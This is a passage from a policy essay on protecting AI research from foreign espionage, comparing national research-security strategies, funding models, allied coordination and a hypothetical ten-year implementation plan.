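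**Closed national programmes** move the most sensitive work into secure facilities, where only approved people can see it. The United States does this with classified research. France and Sweden take a milder approach, with legal security requirements for research organisations engaged in certain sensitive activities. China has gone further than most countries in restricting AI specialists, including by limiting their foreign travel. But its companies also release many open-weight models, so its AI research is far from closed.

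A closed programme has the best chance of keeping an unreleased model from a determined intelligence service. Its main weakness is that it shuts out much of the talent. The OECD reports that many countries have few people with both technical expertise and a security clearance, that clearing foreign researchers can be slow, and that some nationalities are likely to be excluded. Young scientists, who need publications to build a career, may also stay away. The best AI researchers can usually find well-paid jobs elsewhere, so a closed programme could end up protecting mediocre work.

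A country can use all four approaches. Advice suits the many projects with little to lose, checks suit a smaller group, bans suit a few partners, and closed facilities suit a handful of projects. National strategies differ mainly in how many projects they place in each group and how they treat unassessed projects by default.

### Promotion, protection and projection

All four strategies are forms of protection, which is only one part of the policy the OECD describes. It divides security-related science policy into three parts:

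- *Promotion* builds up a country's own abilities. Japan has budgeted up to ¥500 billion (about €3 billion) over ten years for research on technologies that matter to its economic security.
- *Protection* limits what others can take, through measures such as export controls and research security rules.
- *Projection* uses international science to advance national interests, for instance through joint programmes with allies, technical standards and diplomacy. Britain has about 130 science and innovation staff in more than 65 places abroad. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU's first framework for science diplomacy, so that members could "speak with one voice", according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils first science diplomacy strategy as research security risks rise*.

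The division is useful because it makes governments compare policies that different ministries usually run. In the worked example, checking the 160 safer projects would cost £4 million and gain £800,000. The same £4 million would pay for 13 new projects of £300,000 each. For a country that is behind or only level in AI, promotion will often be the better use of the money.

The three kinds of policy can also work against each other. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that much of its research programme for 2028 to 2034 should be "dual-use by design", meaning that projects would consider both military and civilian uses from the start. This could help Europe's armies and companies. It would also give ordinary civilian projects a stated military use, which the OECD warns may lead to more restrictions on working with foreigners. For example, a robotics group that once shared its code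 freely might have to stop because its funder asked it to consider military uses.

To balance the three, the OECD recommends proportionality, partnership and precision. *Partnership* means designing the rules with scientists, companies and other ministries, since each knows things the others do not. *Precision* means using evidence to aim measures at particular risks, and changing them as the technology changes.

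These principles are sensible, but they do not determine which strategy a country should choose. German funders could defend case-by-case review as proportionate, and Canada could defend its list as precise because it names about 100 organisations and does not restrict any others. Choosing between these strategies still requires numerical estimates of their effects.

### The European approach

All 27 EU governments agreed to the 2024 recommendation, which is not legally binding and leaves most decisions to universities and institutes. The Council of the European Union states that the aim is "to manage rather than to avoid risk". The recommendation also asks governments to check how well their policies work through regular resilience tests and simulated incidents. These would produce some of the evidence on benefits that researchers now lack.

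The first official review, the European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), places national policies on a five-stage scale of maturity: initial, exploration, implementation, integration and maintenance. The Commission found that countries, and institutions within the same country, are at very different stages, and called for urgent action.

A serious limit of the Monitor is that its scale describes how settled a policy is rather than how well it works, so a country could reach the top with rules that stop no leaks. The Council had asked for monitoring "based on clear indicators", but the Commission chose a qualitative approach based on case studies. The Commission cautions that the scale does not define how robust a country's measures should be.

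An earlier outside study, *European research security* (James, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025), found the same unevenness in the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The study, conducted for the British government, drew on interviews with more than 85 officials, funders, university managers and experts, and described the position at the end of February 2025. No country had established research security practices across its whole system. In almost every country, a core of institutions had mature practices and others had weaker ones. The institutions with weaker practices were often smaller and less international, or unable to afford the cost.

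The least prepared institutions matter more than the average, because a foreign institute that a well-staffed university in Munich has turned down can approach a smaller one that has never checked a partner. None of the seven countries had an equivalent of Britain's vetting scheme for foreign students and researchers, and only a few had central advice teams. James and colleagues therefore recommend common standards among like-minded countries. They also found that the countries and organisations with the most sophisticated responses were the clearest about weighing security against the benefits of open collaboration. The study compares policies and perceptions, so it can't show whether the mature institutions lose less.

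Later EU steps have been slow. In October 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, promised for the first time to put research security into law, through a planned European Research Area (ERA) Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security* (2025). She also announced measures including a centre of expertise and a platform to help universities check partners. Science Business reported at the time that the centre was due by mid-2026, but ACA, an association that promotes international cooperation between universities, now lists both the centre and the platform for 2027.

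The Commission published its proposal for the Act in December 2026. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement by an alliance of research institutes, describes a common strategic agenda, national research plans and safeguards for research freedom. According to Maassen and Palmowski's *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (2026), public authorities could not require political approval for research questions, and could restrict universities' autonomy only where the public interest requires it. If that text survives, a government that forbids a partnership might have to show that the ban is necessary, which would make proportionality a legal duty rather than advice. The European Parliament and the Council must still adopt the Act, and they could change it substantially.

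The European Commission maintains that Europe does not have to choose between openness and security. One of its officials, Mirko van Muijen, told an online event in November 2026 that the two are not alternatives (Garrison 2026, *From policy to practice*). This is true of some measures, such as requiring researchers to declare who pays them, which makes science both more open and more secure. It is less true of refusing a partnership, where somebody loses a project in exchange for a lower risk, and officials who deny this trade-off have no reason to measure it.

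### Should the rules name countries?

A *country-neutral* rule, which EU documents call "country-agnostic", applies the same risk test to partners from every country without naming any. The European Commission's two main reasons for it are that policies aimed at particular countries can lead to discrimination and stigma, and can cause officials to overlook threats from elsewhere.

Neutral rules can still treat some partners with more suspicion than others. The EU's risk appraisal covers whether the partner's country is under sanctions, respects the rule of law, allows academic freedom or has an aggressive strategy for putting civilian research to military use. These criteria give very different results for a university in Norway and one in Harbin. In practice, they point to a short list of countries. James and colleagues found that people in all seven countries typically identified the same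 three, China, Russia and Iran. Canada's policy is similar. It names organisations rather than countries, but every organisation on its list is in one of those three.

Neutral wording matters when circumstances change, although naming countries might seem more honest. If the army took over a friendly country next year and put its universities under military command, a neutral rule would cover those universities at once, while officials would have to amend a rule that named countries. A neutral rule also covers allies. The EU recommendation applies to every country outside the Union, including the United States, and warns against depending too much on any of them for critical technology. A European laboratory that runs its experiments on an American model could use the same appraisal to prepare for another order like the one of June 2026, which a rule about China would not prompt it to do.

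Naming countries and institutions has some advantages over neutral wording. A small university cannot tell from "limited academic freedom" which institutes in Chengdu work for the army. It needs a name, as MI5 provided in its September alert. Some facts also concern only one country, such as the Chinese law that obliges organisations to share information with the security services. Neutral wording does not guarantee fair treatment either. The OECD warns that both lists and case-by-case reviews can discriminate against particular groups, for instance if a reviewer asks only applicants with Chinese surnames for their scholarship contracts.

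It makes sense to keep laws and funding rules country-neutral and to name specific countries in advice. The EU is moving in this direction, and the recommendation asks the Commission for both general and country-specific tools for checking partners. Germany already does something similar. Its main research funder gives country-neutral guidance, while its academic exchange service and the Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes, have each published a paper on working with China.

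Naming a country can also encourage cooperation. In November 2025 the British government listed four areas in which it wanted to work more closely with China: climate and environmental science, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture and food. DSIT, the science ministry, said that other areas "pose more risk". British researchers in the four listed areas will probably find this more reassuring than a rule that names no country.

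### Is "AI" too broad a category to protect?

AI is not one of the four areas where British ministers want more cooperation with China, but researchers use it in all of them. Suppose teams in Leeds and Shanghai train a model to find tumours in medical scans. The project belongs both to health, which is one of the four areas, and to AI, which British investment law lists as sensitive. Classifying it as health research favours cooperation and classifying it as AI research counts against it, but neither classification shows what the Shanghai team would gain.

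The usual alternative to labelling a whole field as sensitive is a "small yard, high fence", which the OECD describes as strict controls around a few narrow areas. AI includes spam filters and crop forecasts as well as drone swarms, so the field as a whole is too broad for strict controls. In the worked example, if officials treat every AI project as high-risk, they check 200 projects instead of 40, and a net gain of £2.2 million becomes a loss of £1 million.

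One way to narrow the category is by maturity. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-step scale of readiness, from a basic principle to a proven system. In its 2024 advice to NSF, JASON suggested that a project's importance for security may be visible at the first two steps but can be demonstrated only around the move from step five to step six, when a pilot version appears. Under this approach, strong safeguards would wait until then. This works well for a robot, which takes years to go from simulation to a field trial, but less well for software. FlashAttention went from a preprint to a standard tool in ten months, and a trained model may be ready for use on the day its developers finish it.

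For AI, it would be better to define the category by what a partner could take away and what that would let them do. A workable list might contain:

- unreleased weights of a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model matches
- unpublished methods that make training much cheaper
- unpublished code and test data from work on weapons or mass surveillance
- chip designs that export law already controls

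The tumour project would normally fall outside this list, although the hospital's patient records would need their own protection. If the team found a way to train the model with a third less computing power, the list would cover that method until the team decided whether to publish it. The rest of the project could carry on as before. Canada's rule is narrower than a ban on everything that uses AI, but it would still cover a project to improve machine translation of Welsh if one of the partners was listed.

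A narrow list needs someone who understands the research to apply it and keep it up to date, and it will miss dangers that nobody foresaw. In the worked example, the 160 projects that officials leave alone still produce 0.8 leaks a year. A minister who finds that intolerable could have them all checked, but this would cost £4 million and prevent 0.4 of a leak. Each leak prevented would therefore cost £10 million and avoid a loss of £2 million.

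## Sustaining a strategy over many years: ownership, money, allies and review

A list of AI research worth protecting goes out of date quickly. If a third of its entries became obsolete each year and nobody revised it, only about 13% of them, or (2/3)⁵, would still be current after five years. Somebody has to maintain the list, and they need enough money to do it well and the authority to remove entries as well as add them.

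This kind of upkeep is much of what separates a strategy from a pile of rules. A strategy needs:

- a stated aim, such as keeping unreleased model weights from foreign states without driving away foreign researchers
- a map of the research worth protecting and of who holds it
- one owner who answers to parliament for the results
- money promised for several years
- measures of success that could also reveal failure
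- dates on which rules lapse unless somebody renews them

Governments often set no expiry date for restrictions. The 2020 US entry ban on some Chinese graduate students lasts until a president ends it. The export control on model weights stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government announced it would not enforce the control.

### The Turing Institute's report of March 2025

The most detailed British proposal for protecting AI research is *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, by the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre with academics at Cardiff University. DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* calls it the first study of its kind to focus on AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Turing Institute asked government and universities for a long-term strategy to remove cultural and structural barriers to security.

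Some defensive research needs protection too. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives the example of a tool that detects misuse of AI. Anyone who stole it could study it to learn how to avoid detection.

The cultural problem is that academics have to publish to advance, while security work does almost nothing for their careers. Cardiff University's summary adds that academics struggle to predict how others might misuse their research. They also have to spend a lot of time checking foreign partners without clear information about current threats. A researcher who skips the check saves that time and will probably never hear about any harm. Because the system rewards skipping checks, it would be unfair to call these researchers careless.

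Some academics also doubt that there is a threat. RUSI reports that security staff still hear remarks such as "I’d be happy if the North Koreans stole my research", and argues that changing the culture needs strong direction from senior leaders. That would help, but a vice-chancellor's speech about security will change very little if the university still promotes staff only for their papers.

The Turing Institute made 13 recommendations. Cardiff University describes several, including regular official guidance on high-risk foreign institutions and more money for the government's advice team. Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* also lists declassified case studies, security briefings for publishers and a shared store of checks on partners. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* includes the recommendation for a classified map of British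 AI research, and Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* includes the one for standard risk reviews before publication.

The table sorts the main ones by who would have to act. The costs are rough illustrations and do not come from the Turing Institute.

| Who must act | Recommendation | Rough cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry and NPSA | Regular guidance on high-risk foreign institutions | A few staff, and protests from the countries concerned | MI5 named one institute in September; no regular public list |
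| Science ministry | A larger advice team | £800,000 a year for ten advisers | £3 million announced for existing support of various kinds |
| Government | A classified map of AI research | A small team with security clearance | Any map would be secret |
| Security services | Declassified case studies | Little money, but some risk to sources | Universities were still asking in June |
| UKRI | Grants for research security work | Whatever UKRI sets aside | UKRI paid for a seven-month study of academics' awareness |
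| Universities | Accredited training for new staff and research students, as a condition of grants | £3 million a year, if 50,000 people each spend two hours on it | Compulsory at some universities, such as Bath |
| Universities | Risk reviews before publication | About 600 hours a year at a large university | No national requirement |
| Universities | A shared store of checks on partners | £1–2 million a year | No national one; the EU plans a platform for 2027 |

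Most of these measures are cheap. The case studies cost almost nothing, yet universities were still waiting for them 15 months after the report. A security service that declassifies a case risks exposing its sources, while universities get most of the benefit. Money alone won't fix that, so someone with authority over both has to decide that a few real examples are worth the risk.

The compulsory training is the easiest recommendation to enforce but probably among the least useful, because it adds a duty without giving academics more reason to be careful. Grants for security work would do more, since they would let researchers build careers on making shared code or models safer. Pia Hüsch of RUSI told a UK parliamentary committee in July 2025 that recent measures "primarily impose administrative hurdles for researchers", according to the transcript. This is the likely result when a government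 introduces duties before rewards such as grants.

### Money over several years

Canada is the clearest example of steady funding. In 2022 it set up a five-year, C$125 million fund, which the government planned to continue at C$25 million a year. In late 2023 Ben Moore of the Russell Group wrote that Canada divided the money among universities according to how much research each does. Universities spent it on safer laboratories, cybersecurity and their own security teams. Some hired analysts who use public sources to investigate partners.

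In October 2025, Canada awarded nearly C$25 million to 52 institutions, an average of about C$480,000 each (Government of Canada, 2025). That would pay for a team of three or four people. Regular funding matters more than the amount, because a good analyst is unlikely to leave a permanent job for a one-year contract.

Canada pairs the fund with its funding ban on listed partners, so the money helps universities follow a rule they would have to follow anyway. The government also says it wants researchers to feel comfortable asking officials about risks in their projects, and a university with a security team can ask earlier and more precisely. But the figures cover only what universities received. To show that the fund works, Canada would need evidence that funded universities find more problems, or clear harmless projects faster, than before.

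Britain has spent less, and its funding has been less predictable. A 2023 survey cited in Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* found that British universities were spending nearly £11 million a year on security checks. In 2024 the Conservative government, which lost that year's election, was considering more money for universities' security teams, according to The Record. In February 2026 its Labour successor told the House of Lords that it was investing £3 million to strengthen existing support, as Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026) records. That is just over a quarter of what universities were spending annually on security checks in 2023.

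Moore put the cost of a British fund on the Canadian scale at about £25 million a year, about 0.1% of the £20 billion the government then planned to spend on research each year. In the worked example used earlier, where each leak prevented saves £2 million, the fund would have to prevent about 13 leaks a year to pay for itself. It could also cover its cost by letting harmless projects start sooner, if that saved 83 projects a year, worth £300,000 each, that universities would otherwise have lost. Nobody knows whether either number is realistic, so if Britain copies the fund, it should count leaks, delays and lost projects from the start.

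### An owner that outlasts a government

A British research security strategy was still "upcoming" on 25 September 2026, according to Times Higher Education, and there was no sign of it by early December. By then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which might have been expected to own the strategy, no longer existed. Andy Burnham's new government had decided in July to close the department, which was about three and a half years old. A former ministerial adviser quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) took the closure as a sign that Burnham wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

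The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has different priorities. *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the science minister promised to build on his predecessor's work but emphasised competitiveness, reindustrialisation and less bureaucracy. Keeping the benefits of research in Britain fits with research security. Cutting bureaucracy could conflict with it, unless the department drops checks on low-risk projects and spends the savings on better checks for the rest.

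Even without the upheaval, no British body was clearly in charge of research security. The foreign ministry vets students, MI5 publishes guidance, a Cabinet Office unit handles investments, and UKRI sets the conditions on grants. The Council on Geostrategy, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, argues that no existing body focuses enough on the problem. Its paper *China, science and technology* proposes a new one to oversee protective measures across government, with a board of scientists to advise on particular technologies. Chatham House also argues for "a more systemic approach" in its September 2026 paper.

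Decisions under the strategy depend partly on which institution owns it. A science ministry hears from every university that loses a project, and may give too little weight to leaks. A security service has the opposite bias. A small office created by law could report to parliament each year on both leaks and lost research, and would then have to justify how it balances the two. Ministers could still underfund the office, but they would have to change the law to abolish it.

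Divided ownership also produces mixed messages. RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* points out that the British government promoted scientific cooperation with China in November 2025. About three months later, MI5 reportedly called together more than 70 university heads to warn them about intimidation and censorship by hostile states. The two messages are compatible, but a university needs someone who can tell it how both apply to a particular project.

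### The American strategy of August 2026

The United States has handled ownership better than Britain. A 2022 law requires the director of the White House science office to submit a science and technology strategy after each new National Security Strategy. The result is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the first document with that title since the Clinton administration's in 1995 (Willrich, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, 2026). The law makes another 31-year gap less likely.

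The White House wants science and technology to be focused, resilient, agile and secure. To improve security, it plans a single set of security forms for all agencies, automated vetting of grant proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. It also wants agencies to share information about risks. Shared forms would save researchers time. Automated vetting could process far more proposals than human reviewers, but it would have the same base-rate problem as vetting students.

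The strategy is too broad to help a university decide what to protect. It lists 14 critical technology areas, and the entry for AI includes foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), robotics, planning, swarms and ways to keep AI under control, which together cover most of the field. The White House promises more detailed plans for particular technologies. These might follow the example of the FBI-led team of quantum scientists and security officials, which gives advice suited to one field. The strategy mentions no equivalent for AI.

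The strategy has an owner and a date for its replacement, but it sets no deadlines or measures of success, so nobody could use it in 2030 to judge whether the policy had succeeded. The budget priorities are in a separate memo, Kratsios and Vought's *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026).

### Why talent and computing count as security

The White House also promises to attract and retain "top-tier global talent". Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy said global talent "undercuts American workers". The new position makes more sense as security policy, since researchers who leave take their skills with them. But the promise is hard to reconcile with the four-year limit on student visas that the same government announced a month earlier.

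Access to computing power affects whether researchers stay in a country. A university researcher who can't get enough chips at home may join a foreign company or move to a better-equipped country. A public computing centre gives that person a reason to stay, and the government can set rules on who logs in. The Turing Institute also recommended keeping domestic talent as part of its security proposals, according to TechRadar.

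Domestic computing could also protect researchers if a foreign supplier cut them off. The US order of June 2026 showed this risk by stopping foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. *Science diplomacy* (2026), a July report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, concluded that the country lacked its own capabilities in AI, quantum computing and space, and needed an overall plan. An earlier Conservative government had sorted technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with partners and those it could buy access to. According to Times Higher Education, the committee found that none of Labour's publications had mentioned this framework.

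Hosting data centres does not guarantee a country access to them. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) summarises evidence to Parliament that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it. An American company's data centre in Wales would be of little use if the US government ordered the company to stop serving British users. A publicly owned centre would be safer, though it would still need foreign chips.

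Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 British researchers depend completely on one American model, and that each lost working day costs £250 per researcher. An 18-day cut-off, with about 13 working days, would cost £6.5 million, and a six-month cut-off, with 130 working days, would cost £65 million. Insurance against six-month cut-offs would justify a public computing reserve costing £20 million a year only if they happened at least about once every three years. The reserve's value to ordinary research would therefore have to justify most of its cost.

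A cheaper safeguard is to keep good open-weight models ready on university computers. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a university already has. The leading open models are only months behind closed ones, so researchers would lose some performance but could keep working. They should test switching models before they need to, because an experiment designed around one model may not run properly on another. Some of the best open models are Chinese, so reducing dependence on one country would partly mean using software from another.

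MPs and ministers disagreed about how much of a national plan to publish. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, said that publishing a list of technologies needing British investment would be "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but left British technology companies "in the dark". It suggested sharing sensitive details with parliament's intelligence committee. The MPs are right about broad priorities, which any competent intelligence service could guess. Starmer's argument is stronger for a map of particular laboratories, as the Dutch government found when its screening bill risked making one public.

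### Allies and the least strict country

A foreign institute that one country refuses can look for a partner in another. Suppose Britain stops ten projects with an institute, each worth £300,000 to Britain and carrying a 20% chance of a leak that would cost it £2 million. If the institute finds no other partner, Britain avoids £4 million in expected losses and gives up £3 million of research, a gain of £1 million. If six of the projects instead move to allied countries, where leaks are just as likely and would harm Britain just as much, Britain avoids only £1.6 million in expected losses and is £1.4 million worse off. The allies gain those six projects, so they have little reason to turn the institute away.

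Allies have very different rules. The Pentagon and Canada's granting agencies use lists of institutions, while Britain's main funder has no such list. Australia may make a university's right to operate depend on its research security. Times Higher Education's *University registration may hinge on research security safeguards* (2026) reports that a committee was considering this as a new report showed that publicly funded researchers still worked with partners in countries such as Iran and Russia.

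A shared list would stop an institute that one country had turned away from trying the next. It would also help small countries that cannot investigate hundreds of Chinese laboratories themselves. But if the Pentagon listed a harmless civilian university by mistake, every ally would copy the mistake. The allies would therefore need to share their reasons as well as the names, and let each country reject an entry.

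*Refusal notices* would be a milder approach. EU export law already has something similar. Before granting a licence, a member state must check whether another has refused an essentially identical export and, if so, consult that country. For research, a funder or vetting office that refused a project on security grounds could tell its counterparts which partner and technology were involved. They could still approve a similar project, but they would know about the earlier refusal. Each notice should expire after a few years so that one hasty decision does not count against an institute or a scientist indefinitely.

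The White House prefers bilateral agreements. In its "technology prosperity deals", partner countries promise to share information on threats to research, and the United States aims to lead them towards "similarly rigorous practices". This could raise standards quickly, but it could also spread American mistakes, particularly if a country depends on American models and feels unable to refuse.

### Borrowing from the fight against money laundering

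Another option is to copy the reviews that countries use against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, sets standards and organises teams of experts from other countries to review each member. The experts check whether the right laws exist and whether they work. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there.

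Research security reviews could work similarly. Experts from three allied countries might visit Britain, examine a sample of decisions and check how long universities wait for advice. Reviewing results would be a big improvement on the European Commission's five-stage scale, which measures how settled a policy is.

The comparison does not hold for enforcement. A country on a FATF list has trouble moving money, but a country with weak research security may attract more foreign partners. The allies would have to create a penalty, such as excluding that country's institutions from the most sensitive joint projects.

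A well-known side effect of FATF is that banks that fear punishment sometimes drop whole groups of customers instead of checking each one. Charities working in poor or war-torn countries have lost their accounts as a result. Universities that feared a bad review might likewise cut every tie with China. Reviewers should therefore mark a country down for refusing harmless projects as well as for approving dangerous ones.

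The politics have also become harder. RUSI's *Illicit Finance in a Fragmenting World* describes FATF as a product of a time of growing cooperation and questions whether it can stay effective amid war and rivalry. A research security group would probably include only friendly countries, which would make agreement easier. The pace of reviews is another problem, because a full round of FATF reviews takes years and a country's AI research could change completely between visits. Short yearly reviews of a few high-risk areas would suit AI better.

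### A hypothetical ten-year sequence

Suppose a medium-sized country with strong universities starts from scratch in 2027. Its first step has to be recording how things work before the new rules take effect.

| Years | Main steps | What could break them |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Name an owner in law; start recording leaks, delays and refusals; introduce security keys and access logs | Ministers reorganise departments before the law passes |
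| 2028–29 | Pay for shared checking teams at half the universities, chosen at random, then at the rest a year later | An election or a budget crisis ends the funding |
| 2030 | Hold the first allied review; test what happens if a foreign AI supplier cuts off access | A trade dispute stops allies from sharing information |
| 2031 | End every restriction that parliament does not renew | Parliament renews everything without reading the evidence |
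| 2032–35 | Move money towards the measures that worked | The old measures protect research that no longer matters |
| 2036 | Publish an independent evaluation and decide whether to continue | Officials have lost or changed the early records |

The random start in 2028 would allow a fair comparison. If universities with a team cleared harmless projects faster and stopped more dummy files from leaking than those still waiting, the government would have good grounds to keep paying. Universities in the second group would complain about the wait, but a new scheme could hardly hire enough analysts for every university in its first year.

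A change of government is most dangerous to the scheme in its first three years, before there are results to justify keeping it. Britain, for example, must hold its next general election by August 2029, before that period ends. An opposition party might agree to keep the owner and the data collection while remaining free to change which partners to refuse. This is a realistic request, because a new government will want to know what it has inherited, whatever its politics. Multi-year contracts for the checking teams would also make a sudden cut harder.

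One risk of lapse dates is that a useful rule could expire because parliament was too busy to renew it. The law could allow one six-month extension if the owner published a reason.

Fast AI progress would make the plan fail, and political negotiation could not prevent that. Suppose the 2027 list protects a model that finds software flaws, and an equivalent open-weight model appears in 2028. Keeping the restriction until 2031 would burden defenders for three years while protecting almost nothing. Some AI rules should therefore end after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. Protection for a model's weights could lapse three months after a comparable model became freely available, unless the owner showed that the protection still served a purpose.

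Progress could also change what a thief would want. As AI does more of the research itself, a rival might gain more by stealing a leading model than by recruiting a whole team of scientists. Money would then be better spent on protecting the computers that run the model than on vetting people. The White House lists artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, among the developments that could create "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

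A strategy also has to allow for advances that don't come from larger models. In April 2026 the Turing Institute's security centre argued that the next advance was more likely to come from combinations of techniques and specialised systems (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). If such systems needed far fewer chips, export controls on hardware would be less effective and protecting unpublished methods would matter more. A university group could then hold research as sensitive as that held only by large companies today.

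The owner would need uncommitted money and the freedom to move it. Holding back a fifth of a £25 million annual budget would leave £5 million a year for unforeseen threats. The treasury will dislike funding an unspecified purpose, and some of the money will go unspent in quiet years. But if the whole budget is committed to checking teams until 2031, the owner could learn in 2028 that the threat had changed and have no money to respond until the contracts ended.
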